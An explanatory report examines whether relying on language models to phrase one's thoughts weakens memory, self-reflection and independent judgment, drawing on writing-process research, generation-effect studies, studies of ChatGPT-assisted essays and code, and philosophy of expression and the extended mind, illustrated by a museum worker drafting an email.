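# Whether letting AI phrase one's thoughts weakens self-reflection and judgment

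## What it means to let a model phrase one's thoughts

AI-assisted articulation means using a large language model, a program that writes text on request, to put one's own thoughts, feelings or reasons into words. People do it when they answer a colleague, explain a decision or try to write down how they feel about an argument. The model may supply every word or only a few. Researchers and teachers have begun to ask whether people who regularly let a model phrase their thoughts become worse at knowing what they think and at judging for themselves.

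In this report, articulation means putting a thought, feeling or reason into words, in writing or aloud. Self-reflection means examining one's own thoughts, feelings and reasons. Introspection is self-reflection on one's present states of mind, such as noticing that a proposal makes one uneasy. A judgment is a view about what is true or what to do, and it is independent if the person forms it from their own assessment of the reasons, before or apart from seeing an AI's answer. Capacity is what a person can do without help, while performance is how well they do on a particular occasion with whatever help they have.

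### How many people do it

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, reported that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the week before a May 2026 poll, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center found a lower figure, 49% of adults, up from 33% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The two polls may well have defined use differently, but both show steep growth.

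It is harder to establish how much of this use is writing, and how much of that writing expresses people's own views. OpenAI's 2025 study *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (which includes drafting text) and 11% as expressing, which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. Writing was the most common task at work, and Gizmodo reported that it made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Work accounted for 27% of use at the time, so writing at work came to roughly one message in nine. But the study counted emails, documents, editing and translation all as writing, so its figures don't measure how often people let a model phrase what they believe.

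Many users share the worry. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. The poll is evidence of unease, but it can't establish whether users' thinking has changed, because people can overestimate or underestimate their own dependence.

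### An old worry

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers the art of writing to King Thamus. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without being so. Literate people may well have lost some of the memory that reciters of long poems had, though most would think writing was worth the loss. So the story doesn't show that such fears come to nothing, though writers often use it to suggest this.

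Today, writing is the skill that AI help puts at risk. In *Beyond Detection*, Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026) argue that people learn to think through the slow and frustrating work of writing, so a student who outsources it completes the assignment but loses the benefit. They open with the novelist Flannery O'Connor's remark that she did not know what she thought "until I read what I say". Their argument draws on educational theory and classroom practice, and they did not run an experiment. According to the blog post *the process of writing* (2026), the idea that writing is thinking comes partly from a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes. Flower and Hayes divided composing into parts, so we can ask which parts a given kind of AI help takes over.

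### From questions to full drafts

Suppose Marta works at a small museum, and a colleague has proposed closing it on Mondays and Tuesdays to save on staff costs. Marta has to reply by email. She accepts that the museum must save money, but something in the plan bothers her, and she does not yet know exactly what.

The lightest kind of help is scaffolding, which prompts the writer with questions but supplies no text. Marta might be asked which part of the plan she would keep and who would be worse off under it. In answering, she may realise that the school groups come on Tuesdays.

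Grammar correction comes later, when she has already written her reply and the model mends the commas and verb endings.

Inline suggestions appear while she writes. She types "My main worry is" and grey letters complete the sentence with "that visitor numbers will fall". She can accept the words, change them or keep typing, so this is a form of co-writing. Visitor numbers had not been her worry, but the suggestion is sensible and already on the screen.

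She could also type three bullet points (we do need the savings; school groups on Tuesdays; try it for one winter) and ask the model for a draft. The model would then supply the sentences, the tone and the connections between her points.

Or she types "I'm against it" and asks for a reply. The model then supplies the reasons too, and they will probably be plausible. Her request didn't mention that she only half disagrees, so the reply disagrees completely.

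People mix these kinds of help. Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied writing courses at Boston University in which students had ChatGPT subscriptions and could submit work with up to half its text written by ChatGPT. Petrova (2026) reported in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that only 18.6% of 290 prompts asked for new text, and about a quarter asked for revision. Students usually asked for new text in the last quarter of a session, after planning and searching for sources. In the 50 essays, students marked 8.2% of the words as ChatGPT's, and more than half of the students marked none. The students were volunteers, their courses taught them to use ChatGPT with care, and they marked the text themselves, so the figures probably understate how much other students use AI to write.

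### Which part of composing the model takes over

Flower and Hayes described three writing processes: planning (generating and organising ideas), translating (putting them into language) and reviewing (reading and editing the result). Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) explain in *The Work of Writing* that Flower and Hayes intended these as processes that can occur at any time, not as stages. All three draw on the same limited mental resources, so a writer who is struggling with one has less to spare for the others.

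Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, later worked with four smaller processes. A proposer comes up with an idea to express, a translator turns it into a string of words in the head, and a transcriber gets those words onto the page. An evaluator checks what the others produce and can have any of it redone. Hayes dropped planning and revising as separate processes because, he argued, each uses the others; writing down a plan, for example, is already writing. He added transcription because it took more mental effort than he and his colleagues had assumed. Adults transcribed more slowly when they had less verbal working memory (the small store that holds words in mind) to spare, and in one experiment he cites, primary school children produced better texts by dictating than by writing.

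Hayes had no AI helper in view, and applying his processes to one takes some interpretation. For Marta's email the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Kind of help | Proposing ideas | Translating into language | Transcribing | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Marta, with prompts | Marta | Marta | Marta, with prompts |
| Grammar correction | Marta | Marta, with small repairs | Marta, with spelling fixed | Marta for meaning, model for correctness |
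| Inline suggestions | Both | Both | Both | Marta |
| Draft from bullet points | Marta for the points, model for the links between them | Model, apart from the points themselves | Mostly model | Marta, if she reads closely |
| Draft from "I'm against it" | Model, apart from the verdict | Model | Model | Marta, if she reads closely |

Grammar correction takes away little except labour, and the dictation result suggests that removing this kind of labour can leave writers more attention for content. Hayes counts a written plan as a piece of writing, so when Marta writes her bullet points, she has already proposed, worded and judged something before the model starts, though only in a dozen or so words.

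A writer who lets a model do more of the phrasing can still evaluate the result, but she has less to evaluate it against. Hayes notes that writers reject some of their own sentences because the words fail to convey what they mean. Someone who has typed only "I'm against it" has hardly any such meaning to compare the draft with. She can ask whether it reads well and whether she agrees with it, but not so easily whether it says what she meant. Researchers call composing this way reactive writing, and it may lead to different opinions.

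The slogan that writing is thinking doesn't specify whether the benefit comes from finding ideas or from phrasing them. Marina and colleagues recommend an exercise in which a teacher in Oregon had students get essay outlines from ChatGPT and then write the essays by hand. The students let ChatGPT propose much of the content but chose the wording themselves. Marta did nearly the reverse when she put most of the content in her bullet points and left the wording to the model. The students lost more than she did if the benefit comes from finding ideas, and less if it comes from phrasing them. Galbraith and Baaijen doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. They argue that much of what people know about a topic is implicit, and that writers form their content as they write rather than retrieving it ready-made from memory. If they are right, Marta's three points were only a first attempt at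 her objection, and the model's draft kept her from developing it further.

### A claim with three links

The claim that letting AI phrase one's thoughts weakens self-reflection and judgment depends on three smaller claims: that putting a thought into words benefits the person who does it, that AI help removes this benefit, and that repeatedly losing it reduces what the person can do unaided. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

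Researchers can test whether putting a thought into words has any effect by studying people who aren't using AI. A good test randomly assigns people either to put a thought into words or to do something similar, such as thinking silently or reading another person's wording, and then compares the groups on a specific outcome. The choice of outcome matters because putting a thought into words might improve memory without improving self-knowledge.

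To show that AI help removes the benefit, researchers have to measure the same outcome in people who word a thought with a model and people who word it without one. A finding about full drafts will not carry over to grammar correction. The effect also depends on what the person would have done without the model. Marta might have written a careful reply, or she might have let the plan pass. If she would have said nothing, even writing three bullet points put more of her thinking into words.

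A lasting loss of ability is the hardest effect to demonstrate. Researchers would need to measure what people can do alone, have some of them work with AI for weeks or months, and then test everyone again without it. They should repeat this last test, because a drop on the first day may only mean that people are out of practice.

A worse result during AI use doesn't show that a person has become less able to work without it. If Marta sends a poor email because she accepted a poor draft, she may have been in a hurry or trusted the tool too much, and could write as well as ever without it the next day. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which people did worse on reasoning problems because an assistant gave them wrong answers. This shows that they relied on the assistant, but does not by itself show that they had lost the ability to reason. Good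 results with AI don't show that a person can do as well alone, either. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) describes students who rely heavily on AI, do well on the task they practised and then struggle to apply the knowledge alone in new contexts.

Many studies report their results as an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average.

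### Offloading and surrender

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) uses the term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. The person hands over part of the work but stays in control of the whole. Shaw and Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for cases in which the person also gives up that control, adopting the AI's output as their own answer with little scrutiny and no deliberation. In offloading, on their account, the person keeps reasoning and takes in what the machine supplies.

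A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which sum to do, while generative AI can do both. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this contrast to explain why earlier tools greatly improved efficiency without the loss of retained knowledge that it links to generative AI.

The same kind of help can lead to either offloading or surrender. Marta is offloading if she notices that a full draft overstates her objection, cuts a paragraph and puts back the part about savings, but she surrenders if she just skims the draft, finds it reasonable and sends it. A reader can't always tell which happened, because someone who checks a draft and agrees with all of it sends the same email as someone who never checked. Surrender is sometimes reasonable. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best course in some domains, such as risk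 assessment. That defence is weaker for Marta's email, because no system is a better source than Marta on what bothers her about the plan.

The kind of thing Marta hands over to the model also matters. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes stored information, such as a phone number, from commitments that guide what a person later infers and does. If Marta takes her reasons from the draft, she may act on them later, for example by defending them at the next meeting.

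*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that offloading becomes harmful when learners hand over the work that a task is meant to train. That rule is workable in a school, where somebody has decided what an essay is for. But nobody assigned Marta her email as an exercise. Writing it herself might still have trained her, or shown her what her objection was, but only as a side effect of finding the words.

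## How producing one's own words affects memory for them

People remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect and have studied it since the 1970s, so it is a good place to look for evidence that putting a thought into words benefits the person who does it.

### The original experiments

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, wanted to test the common belief that people learn more by doing something than by passively receiving the same information. Some earlier experimenters had let people make up their own answers, so any memory advantage could have come from people choosing words they found easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf needed a task in which people came up with a word themselves but nearly always came up with the same one.

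Students at the University of Toronto worked through a stack of cards. In the generate condition, a card showed one word and the first letter of another, such as "rapid" and "f". The student knew that the two words were synonyms and said "rapid, fast" aloud. In the read condition, the card showed both words and the student read them aloud. Everyone said the same words the same number of times, and the only difference was whether they had to come up with the second word.

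In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards. Half of the students generated the words and half read them. Right afterwards they looked at sets of three words and circled the one they had generated or read. The students who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident when they were right. It made no difference whether they had four seconds per card or worked at their own pace, and the effect was about as strong for rhymes ("save", "cave") as for synonyms and opposites.

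Four more experiments varied the conditions. The effect appeared whether or not students knew a test was coming. It also appeared when they had to write down all the words they could remember instead of recognising them. Over five rounds of study and testing, students still remembered the generated words better, though the gap narrowed in the last two rounds. When students saw one word of a rhyming pair and had to supply the other, they recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

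Slamecka and Graf also tested whether generating a word improved memory for the word printed beside it, since students had to attend to "rapid" to arrive at "fast". In a recognition test, generating improved memory only for the generated words. A later recall test was less clear. Recall of the printed words was 53% against 51%, but this gap was not significantly smaller than the gap for generated words. If the recognition result carries over to co-writing, typing will improve Marta's memory for the words she typed but not for the grey words next to them.

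### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Producing one's own words modestly improves memory for them. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 86 studies and found an average effect size of 0.40. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, analysed 310 experiments and found that people remembered about 10 percentage points more of what they had generated. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. McCurdy and colleagues estimated that the difference would be 8 points in an infinitely large study.

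The generation effect often disappears when each person either generates all the words or reads them all. Most experimenters have the same people do both, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that this makes the effect look larger than it is. People may pay more attention to the words they have to work out, and recalling those words can interfere with recalling the rest. Matuschak, in *Generation effect*, quotes another explanation, that people who generate a whole list remember the individual words better but their order worse, so they may recall no more of the list overall than people who read it. Slamecka and Graf found an effect between separate groups in their first experiment, but they tested recognition, not free recall.

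The study design matters for AI help because people can use a model for some of their sentences or all of them. If Marta writes half an email and accepts AI suggestions for the rest, she will probably remember her own half better. It doesn't follow that people who write all their emails themselves remember more of them than people who have a model write all of theirs.

The effect also depends on the material. In a 1982 experiment described by McCurdy and colleagues, McElroy and Slamecka had people generate rhymes that were either real words ("sand", "band") or nonsense ("sand", "dand"). Generating improved memory only for the real words, although later researchers also found an effect for other meaningful material, such as the solutions to arithmetic problems. Some experimenters have found that people who read the words remember more visual details, such as the colour of the letters, than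 people who generate the words.

Readers who form a mental picture of each word can remember as much as people who generate the words. A writer who reads a model's draft slowly and thinks about what each sentence commits her to may therefore remember it well. But most experiments compare generating words with ordinary reading, which is probably closer to how people treat a draft that looks fine.

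### What happens when a model finishes the sentence

Psychologists still disagree about why the effect occurs. Slamecka and Graf could rule out extra repetition, because both groups said each word once, and the readers had, if anything, more time to rehearse it. The remaining explanations have different implications for Marta, who typed "My main worry is" and accepted the suggested ending, "that visitor numbers will fall".

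Finding a word takes more mental work than reading it, and one explanation is that this work strengthens the memory. In a 1979 experiment by Tyler and colleagues, cited by McCurdy and colleagues, people completed sentences and solved anagrams, and they remembered the answers better when the tasks were hard. If this explanation is right, Marta loses most when a suggestion saves her the most work. She loses almost nothing when the model completes "Thank you for your" with "email", but to finish the sentence about her main worry herself, she would have had to go through her objections and pick one. However, researchers have no common measure of effort, so it is hard to predict which tasks should produce a large effect.

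Others attribute the effect to richer links in meaning. To get from "rapid" to "fast", a person has to search among related words, which may connect the answer more firmly to what she already knows. Hirshman and Bjork argued for a two-factor theory, in which generating a word strengthens both the memory of it and its connection to the word that prompted it. They found that no single factor could explain how the size of the effect varied between tests with and without a cue. Other researchers have extended the theory to connections among all the words on a list. On this view, an accepted ending would be only loosely connected to the words before it and to the rest of the email. A month later, Marta might remember that she had a main worry but not what it was.

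Another possibility is that people remember best when the test calls for the same kind of thinking as they did while learning. The harm to Marta would then depend on what she has to do later. If someone shows her the email and asks whether she sent it, having read it once may be enough. If a colleague asks her at a meeting what she has against the plan, she has to produce a reason herself, which she has practised only if she did so when she wrote the email.

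These explanations can be combined, and McCurdy and colleagues note that the two-factor theory already relies on the match between study and test. All imply that Marta will usually remember an ending she accepted less well than one she came up with herself. They differ on which endings she will forget and when this will show.

### From word pairs to arguments

Writing an email to a colleague is very different from working through a list of word pairs. As Slamecka and Graf pointed out, a student who says "fast" has only retrieved a word she already knew. But someone who works out why a plan bothers her may arrive at a reason she did not have before.

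The effect may be larger in ordinary writing. McCurdy and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied significantly with how tightly a task constrained the answer. For example, a rule, a cue word and the first letters of the answer leave only one or two possibilities, while a cue word alone leaves many. Several experiments they cite found a greater benefit when people had more freedom, and Marta has more freedom in writing her email than any of these tasks allow.

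But letting people choose what to write also brings back the problem that Slamecka and Graf designed their cards to avoid. If Marta remembers her own point about the school groups and forgets the model's point about visitor numbers, it may be because she put hers into words, or because it already mattered to her before she wrote. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare people who held the same reason and differed only in who worded it.

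The benefit of producing one's own words extends to longer texts. In a meta-analysis by Schindler (2023), people learned more when they produced parts of a text's content themselves than when they only read it. The effect size was 0.41, almost the same as for word lists. The effect held for both stories and explanatory texts, and was not due to more time spent on the task. These studies are only partly relevant to phrasing one's own thoughts, because participants were learning material that somebody else had chosen, and nobody asked them to form or defend a view.

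It also matters whether a person needs to remember her exact words or only the reasons behind them. If Marta starts from her three bullet points, the generation effect gives little reason to think she will forget the school groups. She is more likely to forget what the model supplied, such as a sentence explaining how a one-winter trial would meet her objection and still save money. If she types only "I'm against it", she may forget any of the reasons.

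### Essays written with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of memory for AI-assisted writing. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used a language model, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The study took four months.

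Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity while people wrote, using electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). From the recordings they estimated connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They reported the strongest connectivity in people who wrote unaided, less in those who used a search engine and the least in those who used the model. Users of the model also had trouble quoting accurately from the essays they had just written, and they felt the least ownership of them. In the fourth session, people who had stopped using the model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called the overall pattern "cognitive debt", a disadvantage that builds up as people rely on the tool.

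Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, praised the dataset but thought several of the conclusions went too far. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, and a large effect can show up in groups of 18. But the fourth session had only 18 people in total, and some comparisons between essay topics used two to four essays per group.

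The brain results are the weakest part of the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Stanković and colleagues could not establish how Kosmyna's team had chosen those tests or whether it had corrected consistently for running so many. With enough tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The study also called a connection "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections does not measure how active anyone's brain was. By one such count, the model's users showed more engagement than the unaided writers in the beta band, one of the frequency ranges the study covered.

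Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may mean that a person is more deeply engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or are overwhelmed. Composing an essay and prompting a model are different tasks, so we would expect brain activity to differ between them.

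The fourth session also doesn't establish lasting harm. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, so familiarity may have affected both their memory and their brain activity, and no comparison group used its original tool on a familiar topic. According to Stanković and colleagues, the preprint's results section reports that people who had switched from the model to unaided writing quoted more accurately in that session, while its discussion section reports the opposite.

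The finding about quoting in the first three sessions holds up better. Stanković and colleagues accept that users of the model did significantly worse than both other groups, but point out that a model may write more complex sentences, which are harder to quote. They also doubt that quoting one sentence measures learning well, since people can understand an argument without remembering its wording. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

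The search engine group did about as well at quoting as the people who used no tools. Stanković and colleagues see this as a problem for the idea of cognitive debt, because the searchers also relied on an outside tool but showed no deficit. The result fits the generation effect rather well, since people who use a search engine can get ideas and facts from elsewhere but usually still have to write the sentences. The groups were too small to prove that searching does no harm, but the result suggests that memory for wording suffers when people stop writing the sentences themselves, not whenever they get help.

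The lower sense of ownership may have been accurate. If a model wrote much of an essay, the person who submitted it is right to feel that less of it is theirs. The result would be worrying if people disowned views they had worked out themselves, but the study does not show that they did.

### What programming students remembered

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested memory more thoroughly, though for code instead of prose. They gave first-year computer science students 30 minutes to solve three programming problems in C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others Google with its AI features switched off. They analysed 55 of the 59 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 without.

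The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, some about general programming concepts and others about details of their submitted solutions. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student had been in. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
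| Recall score straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time on the problems | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |

The students with ChatGPT wrote better programs and remembered less about them. The difference in recall was fairly large, with an effect size of 0.71 straight afterwards and 0.77 two days later. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, against 48% of those with ChatGPT.

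Neither group's recall score fell much over the 48 hours, and Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in how fast the groups forgot. The students with ChatGPT had apparently taken in less to begin with, as one would expect if the loss occurs when people read a solution instead of producing it. However, the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups, because recalling something tends to make it easier to recall again.

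The experiment can't establish that the students without AI remembered more because they produced the code themselves. They also spent about 50% longer on the problems, so they may have remembered more because they saw the material for longer. Bergh and Vassar reasonably chose not to adjust for time, because ChatGPT was the reason students finished sooner. Their result therefore estimates the total effect of having the tool, including the effect of finishing early.

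Fifteen of the 29 students who used ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. If the generation effect explains the result, the loss should be concentrated among the students who pasted. Fourteen ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line straight afterwards, but Bergh and Vassar did not compare the two kinds of user, so these may not have been the same 14 who wrote their own code. The chatbot's design may also matter. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) examines features that put small obstacles in the user's way.

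AI help clearly can reduce what people remember when the tool is able to do the whole task, but it doesn't always. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help improved the code and had no significant effect on what the learners retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Remembering one's reasons

None of this shows that people who use AI judge worse. Whether a student can quote her essay doesn't tell us how well she argued or understood the question. Remembering one's own reasons might even worsen judgment, if they come to mind so easily that one gives too little weight to new ones. To learn whether using AI affects judgment, researchers would have to test how well people evaluate reasons, which the memory studies did not do.

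Memory matters more directly for self-reflection, because people can re-examine a reason only if they remember it or have a record of it. Suppose the museum tries closing on Mondays and Tuesdays for one winter, and in March the staff discuss whether to continue. If Marta remembers that she was worried about the school groups, she can check the bookings and drop her objection if the schools have moved their visits to Thursdays. If she accepted the model's reason and then forgot it, she may remember only that she opposed the plan, and she can't check whether her reason still holds.

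If she reread her email, she would read that she had been worried about visitor numbers, and she might well believe it.

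## Whether putting a thought into words helps to form it

When Marta starts her email, she can't yet say what bothers her about the plan. If her objection is already complete and lacks only words, she loses little when a model phrases it well, apart from some memory of what she wrote. But if the objection takes shape while she looks for the words, a model that supplies them does part of her thinking. Philosophers have defended both views, and psychologists have tested some of their implications.

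### Saying what one feels in order to find out

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that people find out what they feel by expressing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics*, he starts with someone who notices a disturbance in herself but can't say what it is. By speaking, she becomes conscious of the emotion, and it stops oppressing her. Collingwood meant that her mind has become clear, though the emotion may even grow stronger. He distinguished this from letting off steam, which people can do without learning what was wrong.

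It follows that nobody can plan an expression in advance. If Marta could state her feeling precisely enough to instruct a model, she would already have expressed it. Collingwood also distinguished expressing an emotion from describing it. A description uses general terms, such as "worried", that fit many feelings, while an expression conveys one particular feeling.

On this account, a model given only "I'm against it" can at best describe the sort of unease people tend to have about such plans. That may still help Marta. Collingwood believed that an artist and her audience come to know an emotion together, so a reader can find her own feeling in somebody else's poem. Marta might likewise recognise her unease in a draft, or see that the draft doesn't describe it.

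Collingwood's theory has many critics. In *Artistic Expression as Interpretation*, Dilworth (2004) argues that Collingwood's concept of expression is ambiguous in several ways and can't account for genuinely creative work. Dilworth instead proposes that artists interpret the emotions they start with. Collingwood's theory also gives Marta no good way to tell whether she has found the right words. She is supposed to know because the feeling stops oppressing her, but people may feel relieved by any tidy sentence that lets them stop searching, and a model can produce one in seconds.

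### Changing an attitude by describing it

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar claim about desires and values. In a passage quoted in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life* (Carrigan, 2022), he contrasts calling a table brown, which leaves the table unchanged, with putting a confused or half-formed desire into words, which shapes what the person takes herself to want. Taylor relied on this idea throughout his work, though Scripter (2013) complains in *Moral Articulacy* that Taylor never properly explained what articulation is.

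The American philosopher Richard Moran supplied some of the missing explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), where he examined the parts of Taylor's claim separately. He accepts that people need concepts to have certain emotions. Someone who can only tell feeling good from feeling not so good will not have the many shades of emotion in a Henry James novel, even unnoticed. A model could help here by showing Marta the difference between indignation at the plan and irritation with the colleague who proposed it.

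Believing some descriptions of oneself makes them true. A person who thinks she is ambivalent is at least slightly ambivalent, because ambivalence requires only a little doubt. Thinking she is wholehearted doesn't make her so, because that requires having no doubts. So if a draft leads Marta to think she has mixed feelings about the plan, she will have them to some extent, but a draft in which she supports the plan wholeheartedly can't make her do so.

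In most other cases, Moran argues, a new description changes an attitude only if the person believes it. Someone who comes to believe that her guilt is baseless will normally feel differently, but just writing "my guilt is baseless" as an exercise won't change how she feels. By this reasoning, reading a sentence about visitor numbers, or even sending it, would change Marta's mind only if she came to believe it.

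### Making up one's mind

Moran also distinguishes two things a person can mean by "I don't know what I want." She may have a definite desire that she can't identify, or she may still be choosing. He calls the first a theoretical question, which she answers by discovering a fact about herself, and the second a deliberative question, which she answers by making up her mind. When people deliberate, they mostly look outward. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain would consider the weather, not her own psychology. As O'Brien summarises it, a person learns whether she believes something by actively making up her mind whether it is so.

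On this account, Marta doesn't have to choose the words herself. If she reads a model's suggestion that the plan will reduce visitor numbers, looks at the figures and concludes that it will, she has formed her own view and knows what it is, even though the model worded it.

Marta would be mistaken to treat the draft as evidence about herself and conclude that visitor numbers must be her main worry because they are presented that way in the draft. Moran describes people who treat the outcome of their own deliberation as a mere symptom of what they believe, and compares them to someone who settles a question by tossing a coin and then tosses it again to make sure. Marta would be doing something stranger, because she would be inferring her beliefs from deliberation she had not done.

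What a model can get wrong also depends on whether her question is deliberative or theoretical. The deliberative question, "Should I oppose the plan?", had no settled answer when she sat down, and good reasons from any source can help her reach one. The theoretical question, "What has been bothering me since Monday?", already had an answer. If the school groups had been bothering her, the draft's claim about visitor numbers is still false even if she later agrees with it.

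### Thought without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that thinking does not depend on language, and that people use language chiefly to pass their thoughts on to others.

Much of their evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can neither put sentences together nor understand them, yet they can solve mathematical problems, reason logically, work out causes and effects, and understand what another person believes. Researchers tested these patients to confirm that they had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to move their mouths or hear.

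Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A set of connected areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, responds whenever people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. These areas respond very little when people do mathematics, hold information in mind, read computer code or think about other people's mental states. Those tasks use other areas, some of them nearby.

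Language can also remain intact when thinking is impaired. Some people with brain damage reason poorly but speak normally, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Some deaf children spend years with hardly any language because nobody around them signs. This harms them, and some kinds of reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics and understand chains of causes.

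Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, but his account does little to explain how people with severe aphasia reason so well.

The evidence from aphasia is convincing that people can think without language, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that putting a thought into words often improves it. Similarly, people can multiply without pen and paper, but most do it better with them. Fedorenko and colleagues consider the question of whether language makes thinking easier complex and controversial. Most of the tasks they review are well-defined problems, and none is like Marta's task of working out why a colleague's plan makes her uneasy.

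If Fedorenko and colleagues are right about Marta, she has her objection before she writes, and the main danger is that the model will convey it badly. They point out that ambiguity makes language efficient, because speakers can leave out whatever their listeners already know. Marta's colleague knows about the school groups, last year's cuts and Marta's usual tone. A model given three words from her has none of this information, so it has to fill the gaps with guesses. She can correct them if she has her objection clearly in mind when she reads the draft, but if Collingwood or Taylor is right, she may not have one yet.

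### The extended mind

People have long used objects to think with, and some philosophers conclude that help from AI is not fundamentally new. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gave this argument its best-known form. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to deny that this is thinking just because it happens on a screen, since everyone would call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

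*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) treats language as one of the tools that can form part of thinking, and gives the example of a philosopher who thinks best by writing, developing her ideas as she goes. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always thought with the help of tools, so thinking with a new one, such as AI, is not in itself a sign of decline. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* likewise groups chatbots with older tools for thinking, such as notebooks, diagrams and calculators.

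Clark and Chalmers's argument about a notebook applies less clearly to a model's draft. They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember, and argue that a museum's address in his notebook is one of his beliefs, just as it would be if he remembered it. Otto's case is clear since he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. Marta's chatbot may well have the first two features. But she had not already accepted the reason about visitor numbers, because she had never considered it. Clark and Chalmers are not sure that past acceptance is necessary for belief, but it explains why Otto is entitled to trust his notebook without checking. If Marta trusts a new reason just as automatically, she has surrendered her judgment in Shaw and Nave's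 sense.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the term "midtended cognition" for such cases in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. It lies between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend her mind outward. The term suits inline suggestions well. Marta began the sentence about her main worry and the model finished it, so neither produced it alone.

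The extended-mind argument also leaves open how well people think when the tool is gone. Clark and Chalmers note that removing the outside part of such a system lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would, and they take this as a sign that the tool belongs to the mind. Someone worried about dependence could cite the same drop as the problem. Clark and Chalmers also grant that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right, and the claim that AI weakens judgment is about those abilities.

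### Ideas that appear while drafting

The arguments so far about whether Marta has an objection before she writes have been philosophical. Galbraith and his colleagues have tried to answer the question by studying people as they write.

Earlier theories in the tradition of Flower and Hayes attributed the new ideas people have while writing to deliberate problem-solving. On this view, a skilled writer works out what her readers need, reorganises her material to suit them and comes to see it differently. Baaijen and Galbraith, in *Discovery Through Writing* (2018), accept that this happens but add a second process, which draws on what the writer knows only implicitly. Writing a phrase activates some of this knowledge and gives her a partial version of it. She responds with another phrase that corrects or extends the first, and an idea forms over several short bursts of writing. If they are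 right, an outline can hinder discovery, because the writer then spends her effort wording ideas she has already fixed.

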